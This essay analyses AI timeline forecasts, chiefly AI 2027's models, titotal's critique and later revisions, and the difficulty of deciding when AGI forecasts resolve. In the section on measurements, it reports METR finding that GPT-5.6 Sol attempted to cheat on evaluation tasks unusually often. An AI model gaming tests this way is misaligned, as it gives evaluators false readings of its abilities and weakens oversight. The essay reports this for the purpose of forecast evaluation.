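*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI system that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer thirty times as fast. It must also be efficient enough for the company to run thirty copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

Their simpler method extrapolates METR's record of time horizons. It starts from 15 minutes, the length of task that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time. It assumes that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between 7 months over METR's whole record and 3.5 months since 2024. The method also requires an estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder must have. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half of human work, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.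 Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but that the horizon would have to be much longer on tasks like METR's.

The forecasters divided their probability among three shapes of growth. Lifland gave 45% and Jurkovic 50% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. Lifland gave 45% and Jurkovic 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. They favoured acceleration partly because METR's latest data showed some, and partly because they thought that long-range reasoning carries over from long tasks to longer ones, so going from one-month to two-month tasks should be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

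The model then adds a research speed-up. As AI systems get better at programming, they accelerate work on algorithms, which accounts for half of all AI progress in the model. The multiplier on algorithmic work starts at about 1.1 and, in Lifland's version, reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The other half comes from computing power and is not sped up, so overall progress at that point is (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times the 2024 pace.

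Lifland preferred a second method, benchmarks and gaps. It estimates when AI will reach a top score on RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research, and then adds time for each gap between that test and real work. These estimates are mostly judgement. Lifland estimated that AI would need 6 months of progress to learn to work without ready-made feedback, while Jurkovic estimated 3 months and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 18. Lifland and Jurkovic each got medians of 2027 or 2028 from the two methods. The FutureSearch group used only the second method and got a median of 2032.

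### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic described the superexponential curve in words. A pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the equation. If the first doubling takes T0 and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

t = T0[1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)^(n−1)] = (T0/α)[1 − (1 − α)^n]

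Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1 − α)

The horizon after n doublings is H0 × 2^n, where H0 is the starting horizon. Substituting for n gives

H(t) = H0(1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

With α at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. Because it is negative, the horizon grows without limit as the bracket shrinks towards zero over time. The horizon becomes infinite when t = T0/α, which is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Counting from April 2025, that is the start of 2029. The starting horizon, H0, does not affect this date because it does not appear in T0/α.

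The table shows how long the model takes to reach each forecaster's threshold at the central values, before any research speed-up. A year of work is 2,000 hours.

| Start and target | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 44.8 months | 29.3 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73.3 months | 36.9 months |
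| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years of work | 52.1 | 234.4 months | 44.8 months |

A Reddit user changed the starting time horizon in the published code to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. On the superexponential curve, shortening the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays the superhuman coder by only eight months.

AI Futures Project's December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that doubling time should depend on ability. A system with a shorter horizon would be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. This reply is reasonable. If the curve has to pass through 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds takes about 16 years. The starting horizon and the initial doubling time therefore have to change together.

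AI 2027 also defends the idea of an infinite time horizon. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, so an AI that could do everything experts can do, at every task length, with 80% success would have an infinite 80% horizon by definition. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But it does not follow that acceleration begins at a horizon of 15 minutes, or that 10% per doubling is the right amount. Lifland's intuition is that acceleration becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he concedes that the curve is too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones.

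### What titotal found in the code

METR's record had 11 data points when titotal examined the model. The superexponential curve with research speed-ups has at least six parameters, and the full version of the first method has nine. To show how weakly 11 points constrain the forecast, titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each. One was the superexponential, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling that takes 4.6 months, and each later doubling taking 8.4% less time than the one before. The other also grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity. Both fit the past data about equally well, but by 2030 the superexponential gives an infinite horizon and the other curve gives a horizon of a few months.

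The critique also ran the model backwards, which is called a backcast. The code moved the research multiplier from its starting value to its final value by equal ratios, so halfway from 1.1 to 8.5 it was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Run backwards, the same rule gives a multiplier of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that the AI tools of the time were slowing research down. But in the write-up, Jurkovic estimated that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

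Another problem was a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed past models' horizons and a curve rising through 2027. The caption said each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the curve, which he meant only as a rough illustration. The graph also left out the two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better. When new OpenAI models landed near the curve, Alexander cited this as support for an *AI 2027* prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, did the same but warned that it was "way too early to call".

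In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, the forecasters fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores but entered their own dates into the simulation. The fit put a top score between early 2026 and early 2027, whereas Jurkovic's range was August 2025 to November 2026. The write-up listed these ranges, and titotal withdrew an accusation that it had left them out. Still, a reader could easily have thought that a number based on judgement came from data.

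### The least bad model

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and accepted several of them. The strange backcast came from a bug. Lifland had intended the code to interpolate the amount by which the multiplier exceeds 1. That gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point, and the result can never fall below 1. Fixing the bug delayed the median arrival date of the superhuman coder by nine months. After this fix and the changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median from the first method went from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

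The authors also apologised for the graph, and while checking it they found another bug. The code made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, when they had meant each doubling of the horizon. They point out that the published curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central path, so the new data would have looked even better against the real model. They are right about the direction, but they also say the data were mainly evidence of how fast the horizon was doubling and gave little evidence of whether the doubling was accelerating.

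They defend the model in general terms by arguing that people have to act on some view of when advanced AI will arrive, that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", and that this was one of the least bad models available. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. If they ignore AI, they are in effect assuming that it is far off, and if they avoid long commitments, that it may be close.

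Titotal instead recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI 2027 authors reply that extreme uncertainty could mean an equal chance of general AI in each of the next thousand years, or it could mean taking seriously the short timelines of people at AI companies, and that these call for quite different plans. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised the critique but thought that most claims about AI's future would fail much sooner under the same scrutiny. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of the technical criticism but finds titotal overconfident about what follows from it. Because the code was published, its writer had already been able to run it with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, a test that nobody can run on a hunch.

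A model can be the least bad only in comparison with something, and the obvious rival is METR's plain trend, which doubles every seven months. GPT-5's result was ambiguous. It appeared in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, that implies a doubling time of seven months, exactly the plain trend. Counting from the model's publication in April, it implies about five. (The authors say four, but they seem to have counted the gap between 1 April and 7 August as 3.2 months instead of 4.2.)

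Results from the spring of 2026 fit the model better than earlier ones. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, the seven-month trend predicts a horizon of just under an hour by 8 May 2026. Doubling every 4.5 months predicts 1.9 hours, and the superexponential curve without research speed-ups predicts 2.5. On that date METR listed the preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours, closest to the superexponential curve and furthest from the seven-month baseline. Because this is one AI system and METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime, we can't tell from this result which of the two faster curves has the right shape. But so far the model's short-range predictions have not lost to a simple baseline, which is the first ground for demotion.

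### Five revisions

The forecasts are hard to compare across revisions because the group has changed the event it predicts. In December 2025 it replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using. In November 2026 it emphasised the Superhuman AI Researcher, the equivalent for the whole research staff. The early figures below come from the first method, and the later ones are the forecasters' overall judgements.

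| Version | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 (Lifland's inputs) |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | February 2029 (Lifland's inputs) |
| May 2025 with the bug fixed | Superhuman coder | November 2029 (Lifland's inputs) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2030 (Lifland) |
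| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 (all the authors) |

Lifland revised the model in May 2025 in response to Johnson's criticism. This was a month after publication, too early for any forecast to have failed. The largest change introduced diminishing returns to research by assuming that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress. This added 13 months to the median from the first method. Another change, which added five months, let acceleration begin at any of several later horizons instead of only at the start. By titotal's reading, growth eventually became superexponential in about 90% of simulations, up from about 40%.

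The change to diminishing returns made the model more realistic, and it moved the forecast away from the date in the scenario that had made the group famous. The flexible start for acceleration is more troubling. Two years of steady doubling would have counted against the superexponential curve in the April version, but in the May version it might only mean that the acceleration had not begun. The revision added no near-term prediction to make up for this.

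In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with a single AI Futures Model. It dropped RE-Bench, which the authors agreed had served little purpose, and combined time horizons with one optional gap. It also modelled AI's coding ability separately from its skill at choosing experiments. The simulation begins in 2012, so anyone can compare its output with what happened. The authors' forecasts had moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 for the superhuman coder and was now late 2029 for the Automated Coder.

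Three months later, Kokotajlo's median was back to mid-2028 and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One of the four stated reasons was that Kokotajlo now thought an Automated Coder needed a horizon of one year instead of three. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. So perhaps a third of the shift came from lowering the requirement, and no measurement can show that change to be wrong until a system meets it.

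In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave two reasons for no longer relying on time horizons alone. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and forecasters disagree about how far the time-horizon trend will accelerate. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers.

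In the simple version of the uplift model, the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, its doubling time at five months and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.2 doublings. That is 21 months, ending in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder |
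|---|---|---|
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | Top of the range METR found in a study | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | Bottom of METR's range | April 2030 |

METR thinks its figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate uplift. Still, researchers can measure uplift now, and the model predicts its value for next year. Kokotajlo's numbers imply an uplift of 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June.

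The three ways of setting the finishing line gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate models would be, because the same people chose the inputs and the rest of the model was the same.

### A four per cent surprise

The August model failed a test within three months. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high in November.

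The dates moved sharply earlier as a result. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the authors expect one in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and they call for pausing frontier development or making it much slower.

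The new date came from two methods. The first was simple extrapolation of several trends, such as the quality of AI's research judgement and how much of Anthropic's research it has automated, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The second used the August model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the multiplier of 1.7. The median date in the remaining futures was February 2027, three months away. Also requiring the futures to match a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later.

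Filtering like this is the right procedure if the model is sound. But a result to which the model gave less than 4% is also a reason to doubt the model, and filtering cannot account for that. It keeps the rare combinations of inputs that happen to produce 1.7, and if the model lacks something important, those combinations will only imitate its effect. The authors list possible explanations for the error and say they could not reach strong conclusions.

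The evidence for the surprise is also uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by a true rate anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale, then AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, for a doubled pace, and 1.2 to 2.4 across METR's range. At the bottom of this range, there might have been little AI speedup for the August model to account for.

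### Grading the story

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project also graded the story itself. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compares the story's predictions for 2025 with what happened and expresses each comparison as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It concludes that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix software bugs, fell far short. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

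The 65% pace depends on how the AI 2027 team averaged its predictions. They first combined the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then averaged the categories. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected this method because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. That reason is sensible, but it would have been more convincing if they had published it with the story. In the story, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 84%, from about May 2027 to July 2028.

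The grade for time horizons varies even more, depending on which of the forecast's two published versions is used. The authors report both results. Progress was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path among those in the April 2025 model that produce a superhuman coder in March 2027, which makes the forecast slightly too slow. Progress was only 0.66 times the pace predicted by the faulty curve on the website, which makes the forecast much too fast.

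The same choice will come up again. For the end of 2026, the April 2025 model running at the story's speed predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks. The AI Futures Model, set to the same speed, predicts about a year, four doublings more. A horizon of three months would be well above the first prediction and well below the second. The group has at least published both predictions in advance, along with figures for the leading company's revenue ($55 billion a year), its valuation ($2.5 trillion) and the research speed-up from AI (1.9 times).

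By July 2026 the authors thought 75% was more accurate than 65%, and in August they put the pace at 70% to 90%. In November they calculated that the acceleration implied by METR's report was five months ahead of the story. That figure covers only AI's contribution to research, which had been behind schedule in February, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The reversal in nine months may reflect real progress, but it also shows how uncertain these estimates are.

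### When an added variable is legitimate

Lakatos would ask whether each revision predicted anything new. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober offered a more exact test in a 2004 paper on prediction and overfitting. They ask why a scientist who predicts data should get more credit than one who builds a theory to fit data already known, if both theories fit equally well.

They answer that a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise in the data as well as the underlying pattern. This is called overfitting, and such a theory will predict new data badly. A scientist who makes a prediction in advance cannot have fitted the noise in data that did not yet exist, so success is a sign that the theory is not overfitted. A scientist who fits a theory to existing data might have overfitted it, but if we can check directly that this did not happen, prediction no longer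 has an advantage.

One such check charges a model for every parameter. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that, in large samples, an extra parameter is worth having only if it raises the logarithm of the data's likelihood by more than 1. The charge is higher in small samples. A standard correction for 11 data points, counting the amount of noise as one more parameter in each model, gives these results:

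| Parameters in the curve | How much more probable it must make the data than a plain exponential does |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 14 times |
| 6 | More than a billion times |
| 9 | No improvement would be enough |

So titotal was right that nobody could learn six parameters from METR's record, but Lifland and Jurkovic set most of the parameters by judgement instead. The model with its bug also fitted the past rather badly, whereas an overfitted model fits the past too well. Using judgement risks what titotal calls "smuggling in the answer you want", because a forecaster with many inputs to choose can arrive at the date they expected without noticing.

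Akaike's penalty does not protect against that, but other safeguards exist. In preparing the December model, Lifland estimated how much harder some doublings are than others without seeing what his answers implied for the curve. One comparison implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and another implied 0.7. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at 0.93 and after 15 months at 0.7. The group settled on 0.92, partly because 0.7 matched the past poorly. The choice was therefore partly fitted to old data, but Lifland published the blind estimates, so readers can see how much it mattered. The authors also collected six people's estimates of past research speed-ups before checking them against the repaired code, and they roughly matched. The repaired superexponential curve matched past time horizons too, but the authors attributed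 this largely to luck because they had not run that test before publishing.

A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* raises a related worry about the second method, that people discover new gaps whenever AI crosses the ones they had identified. The reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work. Lifland and Jurkovic had partly guarded against the problem by including a term for gaps they had not thought of, which Lifland set at 5.5 months and the FutureSearch forecasters at 14.7. Stating this allowance in advance lets later results show that it was too small, which would be impossible if forecasters simply added a new gap after each delay.

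### What the revisions justify

Most of the revisions were legitimate by this test. Fixing a bug adds no freedom to a model. Other work, including Davidson's on Bio Anchors, supported diminishing returns to research. The modelers argue that if they left such factors out, they would only adjust for them later by intuition, where nobody could see. That is a good reason to include a variable in an exploratory model, but it doesn't make the resulting date more accurate. The August revision passes most clearly, because it added a quantity that researchers can measure and the model soon gave a probability that turned out badly.

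The later start for acceleration and the shorter horizon requirement are harder to justify. Each made the model fit past results better, or moved the predicted date, without exposing the model to a new test. The group could fix this by stating which horizons, by which dates, would make it abandon the superexponential curve.

Moving the dates later and then earlier again was not a mistake. If a forecaster's revisions always went the same way, anyone could anticipate the next one, and the forecaster should have made it already. But the size of the swings is a reason not to rely heavily on any single date. Someone who planned around Kokotajlo's median would have relaxed in December 2025 and hurried again in April.

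The model's dates should therefore be one input among several, which is roughly how the authors use them. In November they relied on simple extrapolations as much as on the model, and they were right to do so after a surprise they could not explain. A funder can still use the model to show that arrival within a few years is plausible enough to prepare for, but not to decide whether to spend the whole budget by the end of 2027.

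The November forecast's great advantage over Bio Anchors is that it could soon be proved wrong. The forecasters considered it likely that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist by January 2028. If none does, they will have been wrong, unless someone has deliberately slowed development. Because they are also campaigning for a slowdown, they should write down now how large a slowdown would excuse a miss, and how many months of delay it would excuse.

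## Dates for general AI: questions whose answer depends on the scorer

In January 2028, somebody will have to decide whether a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, and people who have seen the same evidence may disagree. People already disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Earlier in the year, an essay in *Nature* had also claimed that AGI existed. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the claim depended on redefining the term.

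IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that even if AGI means matching humans at most tasks, people can still dispute which tasks count and which humans set the standard. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is therefore only as testable as its resolution criteria. For these criteria, question writers have tried listing tests, relying on one person's opinion, and describing the system in ordinary prose.

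### A list of tests

Metaculus asks when "the first general AI system" will be devised, tested and publicly announced. In February 2026 the median forecast from roughly 1,800 forecasters was April 2033, according to a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The system must pass four tests. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction-market site Manifold, gives them in full. One is a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.

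| Requirement | Where scorers could disagree |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to unmask it | One pass is enough, if Metaculus's administrators consider the test "well-designed" |
| Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, using a robot body | An "equivalent" model or a "sufficiently similar" demonstration also counts |
| Average at least 90% on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge | One copy also requires at least 75% in every subject |
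| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer to each | The criteria set no limit on tools or computing time |

The two copies of the question word the MMLU requirement differently. A system that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject would pass under the Longterm Wiki wording and fail under Manifold's. If Metaculus changed the text, people who forecast at different times were answering slightly different questions.

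A "single unified software system" must also pass the tests, not a collection of specialised ones. Suppose a chatbot hands the car over to a separate robot-control model but can describe what the robot is doing. The criteria require roughly that ability as a sign of unity, but they also rule out systems "cobbled together" from specialised parts. Astra raises a similar problem. AGI Society notes that OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, came from another, more capable internal model, so it can't simply be credited to Astra.

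Even a perfect set of tests would leave room for judgment, because the question can resolve without anyone running them. It resolves if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system could pass, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses votes that it could. Brockman's remark presumably doesn't qualify, because he was not talking about these tests, but a more specific press release might. The official date is when the developers first described the system in public, even if the ruling comes later. A committee could therefore decide in 2030 that AGI had arrived in 2027, which could change whose forecast was the most accurate.

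Anthony (2020) opened an easier version on Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It requires an AI system to pass a school mathematics exam and a language-comprehension test, play an old Atari game, and pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick said that AI had passed everything except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). For the Turing test, he counted one that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed. That test lasted five minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum, whereas each judge in a Loebner final questioned four pairs of contestants for 25 minutes a pair. Metaculus's administrators have also said that they take the criterion to require an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Such a judge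 could identify many chatbots by asking for something their developers forbid.

So a careful scorer could count either one or two tests as remaining. Forecasters may be taking the stricter reading seriously. In October 2025, their median for the easier question was October 2027. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, even though AI had advanced quickly in between. Doubts about whether anyone would ever run a suitable Turing test would explain the later date, but doubts about the Atari game might too.

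### One philosopher's opinion

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided defining AGI in one question by asking whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

A "yes" from Bostrom would favour the experts by 9 to 1, which is more than any of the four surprising AI results did in the institute's first round of scoring. A "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, about 1.09 to 1. The comparison therefore depends heavily on one man's answer, and he could give one that is hard to classify, such as that AGI exists in some respects, or not answer at all.

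Even a clear answer would not settle what the forecasters had got right. Someone who expected AGI in 2029 but thought Bostrom would be slow to admit it could honestly have answered 1%. The answer also depends on the choice of judge. The question would have resolved "yes" in September 2026 if it had been about Huang, but not if it had been about Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who co-wrote the reply to *Nature*.

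### A company's prose

In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to turn this into something that could be proved wrong. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, inferred from Anthropic's descriptions that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

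- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people do it;
- do virtually all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory, in most fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough computing power to do them all at once.

Redwood would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. That deadline is generous, since Redwood reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year. But Redwood gives no similar rule for calling the prediction true. If AI could run AI research by July but could not do most office jobs, Anthropic could reasonably claim to have been right about the main point, and its critics could reasonably answer that Nobel-level ability "across most disciplines" means more than AI research.

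It is also unclear how confident Anthropic was. In its blog post it said it expected powerful AI by then, but in the document it sent to the US government it said such systems "could emerge". Redwood took Anthropic's probability to be about 50% and gave its own as about 6%. If powerful AI fails to arrive in time, the result will favour Redwood by 0.94/0.5, or 1.9 to 1. If Anthropic meant 25%, the ratio will be only 1.25 to 1. A company that never states its probability can later claim whichever one makes its forecast look better.

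A sceptic who defines the forecast he expects to fail may define it unfairly. Redwood reduced this risk by quoting Anthropic at length, inviting corrections and explaining its choices before the result was known. It also worked out the intermediate progress to expect if Anthropic was right. For example, AI should have made research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026.

That date has passed, and it is still uncertain whether AI met the milestone, because estimates from Anthropic's staff and from METR fall on opposite sides of it. Redwood had warned that speed-ups would be hard to judge. Time horizons are easier to compare, and they have grown faster than Redwood expected. Redwood extrapolated METR's trend to about three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model passed that in May. This is a reason to take early dates more seriously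 than Redwood did, although a model that can complete three-hour tasks is still far from being able to run a laboratory.

### Measurements that depend on the rules

A number from an independent tester can't always replace this judgement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it handled cheating. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. R&D World reports the results under three rules.

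| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of rule can shift the result by about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol could have done without cheating, while counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

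METR fixed its standard rule in advance, so a question that cited it would resolve at 11.3 hours. But METR said it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Anyone who had asked whether Sol's horizon exceeded a day would have had to choose between the result of METR's usual method and METR's judgement that the method had not worked.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules players have to discover for themselves, caused a different problem. In the spring of 2026, when the best models scored below 1%, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented it as an alarm for AGI. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* was reporting two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

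The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in that harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard one.

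In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. OpenAI was explaining a disappointing result for Sol, but it did so too early for the explanation to be an excuse invented for Astra. Still, a comparison has to use the same harness for both models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and TNW admits that it made this mistake. On the standard harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

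Both scores are valid, but the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the other shows more of what customers can get Astra to do. Allowing any harness would make the test even easier. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, while the official score is 30.16%. A forecast that AI would pass 90% in 2026 would therefore be right or wrong depending on which harness counts, which its author might never have considered.

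### Scoring under the kindest and harshest rulings

A team can score a model before settling every dispute. It can score the model twice, once counting every disputed outcome in the model's favour and once counting every one against it.

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance to each of 20 events. Twelve clearly happen, three clearly don't, and scorers disagree about the other five. An event that happens adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the model's total Brier score, where lower is better, and one that doesn't adds 0.8² = 0.64. Changing the ruling on one disputed event therefore changes the total by 0.6, and switching all five from "happened" to "didn't happen" raises the mean by 5 × 0.6/20 = 0.15. The table compares the model with a baseline that gives every event 60%, perhaps because that is how often similar events have happened.

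| Disputed events ruled to have happened | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The model beats the baseline if scorers decide that at least three of the disputed events happened, and loses to it if they decide that fewer than two did. These 20 questions therefore don't show whether the model is better than the baseline. One decision can settle several disputes at once, which makes it more likely that all five resolve the same way. For example, if all five questions were about benchmark scores, a single rule about harnesses might have this effect.

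A flip like this justifies neither promoting nor demoting the model. The fourth proposed ground mentions only unearned credit, but loose criteria can just as easily produce unearned blame. The disputes would not matter if the model won under every ruling, or if it lost under every ruling, as the vaguely worded Parkfield forecast did. But the grade for AI 2027's time horizons depended on which published curve the scorer used.

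The team can fairly ask for another test if outsiders worded the questions badly. But if the team chose the wording itself, it should not keep basing decisions on the model while the forecasts that might discredit it can't be scored.

### What the repairs cost

The most direct fix is to name the person who will decide the outcome. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because he thought such experts were biased. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* instead named two people who had publicly disagreed: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put the probability above 16%, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who put it below 8%. It resolves "yes" if either acknowledges that AI has succeeded. Requiring Christiano's acknowledgement would have been safer, since a "yes" counted against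 him. A named judge can still die, lose interest or change standards, and forecasters will partly be predicting the judge, as with Bostrom. It helps if the judge doesn't know the model's forecast.

A question with a fallback source can still be resolved if its main source disappears. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) had a median forecast of 2031, but Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" about a month after it opened. The competition had last taken place in 2019. The question could have allowed a comparable contest, but then somebody would have had to decide which contests were comparable.

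Question writers can also spell out the conditions of a test. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) specifies the exact leaderboard column for an earlier ARC test. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, about RE-Bench, lets AI systems submit the best of several attempts, because the human participants could also see their scores as they worked. It limits the AI's computing costs to what a human would earn for the same work. But if the answers were in a model's training data, the rules let the scorer choose between adjusting its score and disqualifying it. Forecasters may also skip long rules because they take time to read.

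Voiding disputed questions can favour one side. In the example above, dropping the five disputed events leaves the model with a score of 0.16 and the baseline with 0.20, so the model beats the baseline. But people argue most about events that almost happened, so if a model predicts success for near misses, voiding would remove its worst forecasts. A voiding rule should therefore cover specific failures, such as a test that its organisers withdraw, and the team should report how many questions it removed.

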